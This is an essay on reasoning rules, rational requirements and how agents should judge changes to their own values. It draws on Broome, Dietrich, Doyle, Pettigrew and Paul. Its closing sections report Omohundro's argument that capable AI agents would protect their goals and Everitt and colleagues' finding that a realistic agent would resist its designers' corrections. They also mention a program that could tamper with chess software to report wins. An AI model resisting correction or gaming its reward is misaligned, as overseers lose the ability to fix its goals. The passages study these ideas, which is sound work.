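A reasoning system S is a set of such rules. The agent applies them until none adds anything, and the result is C|S.

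On Broome's account, a rule of reasoning can't remove an attitude or use the absence of one as a premise. Mara can conclude that she ought to stop preferring the bus to the train, but this only gives her another belief. If the preference then disappears, Broome attributes the loss to an automatic process, not to reasoning.

This makes reasoning more one-sided than rationality. Mara could satisfy a closedness requirement either by accepting the conclusion or by giving up a premise, but a rule of this kind can only lead her to accept the conclusion.

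### What reasoning can achieve

Dietrich and colleagues say that a reasoning system achieves a requirement if the agent satisfies it after reasoning, whatever state the agent started in. They call a state consistent if adding attitudes could make it rational. A system preserves consistency, in their terms, if it never turns a consistent state into an inconsistent one.

For any theory of rationality, some reasoning system provably achieves every closedness requirement and preserves consistency. The proof uses one rule for each closedness requirement, with the same premises and conclusion. Once the rules add nothing new, the agent meets all of these requirements. If the agent began in a consistent state, that state is part of some rational one. The rational state contains every conclusion that the rules can draw from attitudes within it, so reasoning never takes the agent outside it, and the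 agent's attitudes stay consistent. Real agents could manage with fewer rules. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to D can reach a preference for A over D by applying transitivity twice, without a special rule for four options.

By contrast, no reasoning system achieves any consistency requirement. To prove this, Dietrich and colleagues start with an agent that holds every attitude in a set the requirement forbids. They assume that reasoning only adds attitudes, so the agent still holds all of them afterwards. The proof depends on this assumption. It shows only that reasoning can't repair an inconsistency, since an agent that starts out consistent can remain so.

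Some reasoning system achieves all of a theory's completeness requirements, because a rule doesn't need premises. But such a system can make consistent attitudes inconsistent. Mara could adopt the rule "always prefer the train to the car", which would ensure that she has a preference between the two. If she already prefers the car to the bus and the bus to the train, her preferences are consistent before she applies the rule and circular afterwards.

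Dietrich and colleagues show that this problem is general. They call an attitude falsifiable if adding it would make some consistent state inconsistent. If every attitude that could satisfy a completeness requirement is falsifiable, no system that preserves consistency achieves that requirement. A system that achieves the requirement from every state must achieve it from the empty state, so it produces one of these attitudes from no premises. It then produces the same attitude in every other state, including a consistent state that the attitude makes inconsistent.

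Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2023), in *Abstract rationality*, extend these results to the state as a whole. A state is complete if the agent could make it rational by removing attitudes. It is closed if it contains every attitude that belongs to all the rational states that include it. They prove that, for any theory of rationality:

- Some reasoning system achieves closedness while preserving consistency.
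- No reasoning system achieves consistency, unless the theory counts every state as consistent.
- No reasoning system achieves completeness while preserving consistency, unless every state that contains all the unfalsifiable attitudes is complete.
- No reasoning system achieves full rationality, unless the theory counts every state as consistent.

The result about completeness matters to behavioural economists, who study how people's choices depart from the standard theory and often attribute the departures to errors of reasoning. Suppose Mara takes the train when a travel website lists it first, and drives when the website lists the car first. She may have made no error, because she may have no preference between the two and no way to reason towards one. The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that rationality requires complete preferences. Dietrich and colleagues take this view seriously,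 but doubt that a theory of choice could drop all requirements of this sort, because an agent with several equally good options still has to pick one.

### An agent with circular preferences

Suppose Mara prefers the train to the car, the car to the bus, and the bus to the train, and her only rule is transitivity.

| Stage | Preferences she adds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3 |
| She applies the rule to each pair of her original preferences | Train over bus, car over train, bus over car | 6 |
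| She applies it to the results | Train over train, car over car, bus over bus | 9 |

Her preferences are now transitive. But she has three pairs of directly contradictory preferences, having started with none, and she prefers each option to itself. If she also has a rule for intending whatever she prefers to every alternative, she will intend to take the train, the car and the bus.

A system that achieved every closedness requirement would lead Mara to hold every possible attitude. A condition is a requirement of a theory if all rational states meet it. No rational state contains Mara's circular preferences, so all rational states trivially meet the condition "if you have these preferences, believe that the moon is made of cheese". The same is true for any other attitude in place of that belief. This resembles the rule in ordinary logic that a contradiction implies everything. The theorem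 about closedness is therefore reassuring only for agents who start out consistent.

Dietrich and colleagues suggest several ways reasoning might indirectly help to remove an attitude. It could undermine the grounds for the attitude, which might then fade. For example, if Mara concludes that she has no good reason to prefer the bus to the train, that preference may be gone by the next morning. Some attitudes may also need refreshing to survive, and a new, conflicting attitude could prevent this. Or an attitude she reaches by conscious reasoning could crowd out one she has never thought about. These suggestions are plausible, but they rely on processes that the model doesn't describe, so it can't predict which of her three preferences Mara will lose.

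### Choosing between rival conclusions

In an old philosophical story, a donkey known as Buridan's ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it can't choose between them. Broome answers that the donkey can reason its way to intending to take the left bale or to intending to take the right one. A correct rule leads to each intention, and the donkey is free to apply whichever rule it likes.

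Dietrich and colleagues object that nothing in this account stops the donkey from applying both rules and intending to go both ways. Since reasoning can't remove an intention, the donkey would then keep both. They prove a more general version of their completeness theorem for requirements of the form "if you hold all the attitudes in P, hold at least one in U". Some system achieves all such requirements, but no system that preserves consistency can achieve one if each attitude in U conflicts with some consistent state that contains P.

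Dietrich and Staras consider how people avoid this double conclusion. In their example, someone intends to visit Venice and believes that the boat and the train are equally good and are the only ways to get there. Mara is in the same position if the 8:00 and the 8:10 would suit her equally well. Dietrich and Staras offer four explanations of how she could come to intend to take one of these trains without also intending to take the other.

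| Why Mara, having settled on the 8:00, doesn't also intend to take the 8:10 | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| She reasons only as far as "the 8:00 or the 8:10", and something else narrows this down | People often reason directly to one option, and if reasoning does the narrowing, the problem returns |
| Her reasoning depends on her having neither intention, which is no longer so | She can be conscious of a belief that she has no intention, but not of the absence itself |
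| Her intention to take the 8:00 comes to mind and stops her from reasoning to the other | She has to remember it |
| Her reasoning needs the further belief that she hasn't chosen yet, which is now false | She needs a belief about her own mind |

Broome's forgetful shopper is a problem for the last two explanations. In early August, his plan for Thursday might not come to mind, and he could believe he had made no special plan for that week. He could then form a second intention that conflicts with the first.

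Dietrich and Staras represent all four explanations with one kind of rule, which has a set of premises P and a set of possible conclusions K. If the agent holds everything in P and nothing in K, it adds any one member of K. Reasoning is then indeterministic, since the same starting state can lead to several results.

Even so, when an agent starts with extra attitudes, her final state still includes a final state she could have reached without them. Dietrich and Staras prove that this holds for every system of such rules. For example, if Mara starts with no intention, she can end up intending to take either train. If she already intends to take the 8:10, she keeps that intention and adds no other, so her final state includes one she could have reached without it.

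Dietrich and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that rules of this kind would also let an agent reason its way to completeness. The agent would need to be careful about when it applies them. Suppose Mara prefers the car to the bus and the bus to the train, and follows a rule to form a preference between the train and the car or become indifferent between them. If she uses this rule immediately, she may come to prefer the train, which would make her preferences circular. If she applies transitivity first, she will prefer the car to the train, and the rule will add nothing.

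Choice between conclusions also makes reasoning in attitudes hard to describe with ordinary logic. For beliefs, a logician can look at what the contents imply, but that doesn't work when an inference mixes different attitudes. For example, Mara may hate the rain and believe that rain makes the pavement wet, but she won't conclude that she should intend the pavement to be wet. A logic with symbols for belief and intention could include the rule that "Mara believes she ought to go" implies "Mara intends to go", but this describes reasoning about a rational person's attitudes, not the process by which Mara forms the intention.

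Dietrich and Staras argue that such a logic wouldn't correctly predict the result of Mara's reasoning, because she can reach attitudes that her earlier ones don't imply. Her earlier attitudes don't imply an intention to take the 8:00, for example, since she could just as well have chosen the 8:10. Dietrich and Staras also doubt that her attitudes imply the broader intention to take one or the other, because she can get to her meeting by intending to take the 8:00 without ever having had the broader intention. At best, the logic would predict only the attitudes that she would reach whether she chose the 8:00 or the 8:10.

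### When a step can also remove attitudes

In Doyle's model and in AGM, a change of mind can remove attitudes. Dietrich and colleagues accept that reasoning could achieve consistency and completeness, as well as closedness, if it could start from the absence of an attitude and also produce such an absence. Mara could then have a rule such as "if you prefer the train to the car and the car to the bus, stop preferring the bus to the train".

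The philosopher Drucker argues that reasoning does remove attitudes. As Dietrich and colleagues describe his view, when an argument convinces someone who believes it is raining that it isn't, that person reasons both to the new belief and to the loss of the old one. Dietrich and colleagues reply that only the new belief is explicit in the argument, and they treat the loss as automatic. Both sides agree that the person loses the old belief, and differ mainly over how much of the change the person consciously controls.

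If Drucker is right, Mara drops a preference whenever she reaches the opposite one by reasoning. Her preferences would then stop being circular after a single inference, but her new ranking would depend on which inference she made.

| Mara's first inference | What she drops | Her new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Train over car and car over bus, so train over bus | Bus over train | Train, car, bus |
| Car over bus and bus over train, so car over train | Train over car | Car, bus, train |
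| Bus over train and train over car, so bus over car | Car over bus | Bus, train, car |

All three rankings are consistent and transitive, but each puts a different option first. If reasoning only adds attitudes and each rule has a single conclusion, a finite set of rules leads to the same attitudes whatever the order of the steps. A rule that applies now will still apply later, because nothing can remove its premises. If steps can also remove attitudes, an early step can remove the premises of a later one.

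Removing attitudes can also prevent reasoning from ever ending. Suppose that when two preferences conflict, Mara keeps the older one. She infers from two premises that she prefers the train to the bus, notices that she already prefers the bus to the train, and drops the new preference. But she still has both premises, so she draws and drops the same conclusion forever. If reasoning steps only add attitudes, an agent with a finite number of possible attitudes must eventually stop, because it runs out of attitudes to add.

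To stop, Mara has to give up one of the premises too, as she would in an AGM contraction. A safe procedure for preferences like hers is to drop one preference from every circle before applying transitivity. Transitivity can't create a circle where there was none, so she will end up with consistent preferences. But she still has to decide which preferences to drop.

### What degrees of fixity would decide

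The Broomean model has no degrees of fixity. It can include graded attitudes, such as believing something with probability 0.8 or desiring something to degree 7, but these grades measure strength rather than fixity. No reasoning rule can remove an attitude, so all attitudes are equally fixed with respect to reasoning.

Suppose we let rules remove attitudes and give each of Mara's preferences a firmness: 3 for train over car, 2 for car over bus, and 1 for bus over train. A preference that she infers is as firm as the weaker of its two premises, and when two preferences conflict, she drops the less firm one. From her two firmest preferences, she infers with firmness 2 that she prefers the train to the bus, so she drops her preference for the bus over the train. The other two inferences rely on that weak preference, so their conclusions have a firmness of only 1, and she drops them because they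 conflict with firmer preferences. As long as she eventually makes the inference from her two firmest preferences, she will end up ranking the train first, the car second and the bus last, whichever inference she tries first.

Fixity therefore determines which preference Mara gives up and makes the order of her steps matter less. It can't do this when the relevant preferences are equally firm. If her preference for the car over the bus also had a firmness of 1, she would still keep her preference for the train over the car, but she could restore consistency by dropping either of the others. Dropping her preference for the bus over the train would put the bus last, while dropping her preference for the car over the bus would put it first.

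## Which values should judge a change in an agent's own values?

When Mara's preferences conflict, she can decide which to drop by how firmly she holds each one. Firmness helps less when she has to choose between whole, coherent sets of values. Suppose she has grown tired of her job and is rethinking what she wants from life. She could come to care mostly about her friends, her career or money. She has to compare these changes using some set of preferences, but her preferences are what would change.

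### Judging by present values or by later ones

Doyle offers two rules that use an agent's own preferences to determine which possible next state counts as nearest. Under predicted conservatism, the agent ranks the possible states by its present preferences. Under ratified conservatism, a state qualifies only if the agent, once in that state, would rank it at least as high as every alternative. Doyle borrowed the word "ratified" from Richard Jeffrey, who had proposed a similar test for decisions.

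Suppose Mara cares mostly about her friends in state A, her career in state B, and money in state C.

| Mara's state | The state she would rank first |
|---|---|
| Present | A |
| A | A |
| B | B |
| C | A |

Predicted conservatism permits only A. Ratified conservatism permits A and B, and rules out C because she would wish she had moved to A. Ratified conservatism doesn't depend on her present preferences, so it gives her no reason to choose A over B.

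Ratified conservatism can also permit no state. Suppose Mara would envy ambitious people if she lived for her friends, and would miss her friends if she lived for her career. She would rank B first in A and A first in B, so no state qualifies. Predicted conservatism still permits A. But if she applies it again in A, she has to move to B, and from there back to A.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, a would-be novelist with a problem like this. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards, and the novel would meet her present standards but not her new ones, so she would regret writing it. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay the same and she would regret that choice too.

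A bigger problem for ratified conservatism is that people often come to approve of whatever they chose. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. She would now much rather wait. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange it for any other. Ratified conservatism therefore permits her to conceive now, though her later approval is a poor reason to do so.

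The same problem affects a test for nudges, which are small prompts meant to steer people's choices. A nudge passes the test if people judge it legitimate after it has worked. As Pettigrew reports, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that people may approve only because the nudge led them to change their values.

Predicted conservatism handles Deborah's case well, and it doesn't force agents to keep the values they have. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and thinks joking a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more. His present preferences include this preference about his own preferences, so they can rank a changed state first. The rule's weakness is that it depends entirely on the agent's present state, so it gives Mara no way to improve bad values if she is content with them.

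### People who choose how to judge their lives

An agent could also give some weight to both sets of values. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, suppose that people choose the worldview by which they judge their experiences. When they consider a new worldview, they judge the life it would lead to partly by that worldview and partly by the one they have now:

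value = (1 − λ) × value by the new worldview + λ × value by the present worldview

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. Bernheim and colleagues call a person with a low λ flexible, so λ measures how fixed a person's whole outlook is.

Suppose Mara can judge her life by her career or by her time at home, and can work long hours or short ones.

| | Long hours | Short hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by career | 6 | 2 |
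| Judged by time at home | 1 | 10 |

She now judges by career and works long hours. If she stays as she is, each year is worth 6. If she changes her worldview and works short hours, each year is worth 10(1 − λ) + 2λ, or 10 − 8λ. She should change if λ is below 0.5, and otherwise stay.

People can also mix two worldviews. Bernheim and colleagues prove that a person with a mixture moves straight to one of the pure worldviews and stays there if, as in this case, each way of living is worth more by the worldview that favours it than by the other. When λ is 0.75, Mara will keep judging entirely by career if she does so now, but she will switch to judging entirely by her time at home if she already gives it a quarter of the weight.

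The result is different when one worldview makes everything look better. Suppose Mara can be demanding or easygoing.

| | Long hours | Short hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as a demanding person | 4 | 0 |
| Judged as an easygoing person | 5 | 6 |

Bernheim and colleagues prove that if she foresees her later choices and her λ is strictly between 0 and 1, she will eventually become easygoing. Suppose she starts out entirely demanding, λ is 1/3, and each year matters 0.8 times as much to her as the year before. Their formulas give the demanding worldview a weight of 0.68 after one year, 0.2 after two and 0 after three. She works long hours until the last step.

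She changes gradually because she still thinks badly of short hours. Becoming slightly more easygoing makes her long hours more pleasant, while changing completely would make her cut them at once. But each step makes the next more attractive. If λ were 0.2, she would change completely in one year, and if it were 0.5, it would take 15 years. Fixity only delays the change here, whereas it could prevent it in the first example.

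This theory could describe how people learn to care less about work, or how they slide into a way of life they once thought worthless. But it requires comparing a value of 10 under one worldview with a value of 6 under another. Doyle's rules avoid such comparisons because they use only the agent's ranking in each state.

### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Bernheim and colleagues describe how people's values might change, while Pettigrew asks how people should make decisions when their values may change. He faced this question during the years he spent deciding whether to adopt a child. He proposes that people treat their past, present and future selves as members of a group with different values, and decide as he thinks such a group should.

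Under the rule that Pettigrew defends, people use their present probabilities but average the utilities of their different selves:

value of an act = Σ P(outcome) × (weighted average of the selves' utilities for that outcome)

One of his examples is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values conformity slightly more than self-direction. Conservation work suits those values, while police work would frustrate her. But if she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

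Suppose, using invented numbers, that conservation work is worth 8 to Aneri and wouldn't change her values. Police work is worth 3 by her present values, but she is 0.9 confident that it would give her new values, by which it is worth 9. If she weights her present and future selves equally, police work is worth (3 + 9) / 2 = 6 if her values change and 3 if they don't, so its expected value is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7.

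| Weight on her present values | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 0 | 8.4 | 8 |

She should join the police only if she gives her present values almost no weight. The answer thus depends heavily on the weights, and Pettigrew spends half the book on how to choose them. Past selves make that choice harder. In one of his examples, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now cares only about physics. If all her past years counted equally, they could outweigh her present ambition.

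One objection is that the answer can depend on how finely Aneri divides up the outcomes. Suppose her future self would value police work at 10 with a promotion and 5 without, and would be 0.8 confident of getting one, which gives the 9. Aneri is now only 0.2 confident of a promotion. If she treats "police officer" as a single outcome, she uses the 9, which depends on her future self's higher confidence. If she treats promotion and no promotion as separate outcomes, she uses her own present confidence and gets 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. Police work is then worth only 5.7, even if she gives her present values no weight, and she should choose conservation.

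Pettigrew replies that the outcomes should specify everything that any of her selves cares about. His reply implies that she should use the 6, and it fits his rule that she should rely on her present probabilities. But she can specify the outcomes this way only if she knows what her future selves will care about.

### Values that nobody can foresee

The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that people can always know this. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she discusses experiences that change what someone values, which she calls personally transformative. Some are also epistemically transformative, meaning that people learn something from them that they couldn't have learned any other way. Her best-known example is becoming a parent. If Mara can't know what having a child would be like for her, she can't say how much she would value it, so she has no utility to put into the calculation.

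One reply is that Mara can assign probabilities to the unknown utility. She could look at how other people's values changed when they became parents, and conclude that she has a 0.7 chance of valuing the life at 9 and a 0.3 chance of valuing it at 2, which gives an expected utility of 6.9. Paul answers that choosing this way would be inauthentic, because Mara would be relying on statistics about other people instead of her own understanding of the life she was choosing. Paul suggests that Mara could instead decide whether she wants to discover who she would become.

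The reply seems right that ignorance alone doesn't prevent a rational choice, since Mara regularly acts on probabilities she got from other people. But she would still have to decide how much weight to give values she doesn't yet understand. Ratified conservatism is no easier to apply, because she can't tell how she would rank her alternatives as a parent.

### Would a capable agent protect its goals?

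Artificial intelligence researchers have a more practical reason to ask which values judge a change, because a program might be able to rewrite its own goals. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk about the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If somebody persuaded it to want to burn them, it would spend its future working against what it now wants, so an agent that foresees this will refuse to change.

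The argument relies on several premises:

- The agent has goals that govern all its choices, including choices about itself.
- Those goals concern the world and not which goals the agent has.
- The agent can foresee how new goals would change its actions.
- New goals affect the world only through those actions.
- The agent judges the results by its present goals.

Pettigrew disputes the last premise as a rule for rational people, because he thinks future values can deserve weight too. Bernheim's flexible people don't follow that premise. Paul's cases raise doubts about the agent's foresight, and Giang's wish to be less serious is about his own values.

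Omohundro himself allows three exceptions. An agent could have the odd goal of storing a different goal from the one it has. It might delete part of a very large description of its goals to save memory. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge and let others know, to deter them from harming it. The last exception resembles Kavka's toxin puzzle because the agent benefits from having an attitude, though acting on it may later harm the agent. The new goal has effects beyond the agent's own actions because it changes what other agents do.

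*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when the argument holds. At each step, an agent gains a utility between 0 and 1 and can replace its utility function. It maximises its total utility, with later steps discounted. In the paper's example, a program plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

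Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program earns an average reward of 0.6 per step if it keeps trying to win and 0.1 if it stops caring about its moves. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a constant utility of u per step is worth u / (1 − 0.9), or 10u, in total. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent might evaluate the change.

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Keep the goal | Replace it |
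|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming that it will play as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, taking into account that it will play differently | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because it foresees that it would lose more games with a new one. The realistic agent follows the same principle as predicted conservatism, whereas the hedonistic agent relies on the approval it would give after the change. A utility function that always returns 1 would also pass Doyle's ratified test, since an agent that has it rates every state equally high.

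Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will choose the best actions by that function in any situation it reaches. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to run faster. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so, a condition that Everitt and colleagues don't need.

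They assume that the agent knows what each modification would do, that its utility doesn't depend on the modifications themselves, and that its surroundings don't respond to them. These assumptions exclude Giang's wish and the threat of revenge. The theorem also doesn't rule out the program tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins, because that changes the program's input, not its utility function.

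How good it is for an agent to protect its goal depends on how good the goal is. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent would resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers meant the agent's utility function to change as it learned what people value, the agent would prefer to stop learning.

### Does the agent have a fixed goal to protect?

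In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist disputed the premise that such an agent has a single, lasting goal. The post concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can reason and plan across many fields. Writers on the subject often assume that an AGI's abilities sit inside a "wrapper", a fixed goal that controls how the machine uses them and that nothing inside the wrapper can change. Nostalgebraist accepted that an agent with this structure would protect its goal, but found no explanation of why the structure would arise. Humans became far more capable than other apes without it, and they often welcome changes in their goals. An AGI that resembled humans in this way might be unsure about morality and open to persuasion.

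According to one reply to the post, unstable goals tend to become stable. In its example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf or find a cure, and the werewolf has a reason to stop her. Each wants a stable goal, but they disagree about which. They might also agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, to avoid wasting effort undoing each other's work. This compromise could look much like Pettigrew's weighted average.

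The argument works for Alice because both versions of her care about what happens while the other is in charge. If Mara wants coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, neither desire gives her a reason to suppress the other. So an agent whose goals mostly concern its present situation may never try to keep them from changing. Defenders of the goal-preservation argument need to show that a capable agent's goals would usually extend over its whole future and that, unlike Giang, it wouldn't prefer to let some of them change.

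Another reply describes a learning system's values as a range of possible values that depends on the situation and changes with experience. When the system meets a new kind of problem, its existing values may give it a reason to add another. For example, someone with ordinary moral rules, such as not stealing, might find that the rules don't help much in choosing a charity. This person might consider utilitarianism, notice where it conflicts with the old rules, and then restrict, revise or reject it. On this view, an agent can judge every change by its present values, as Omohundro expects, and still end up with values it didn't have at the start.
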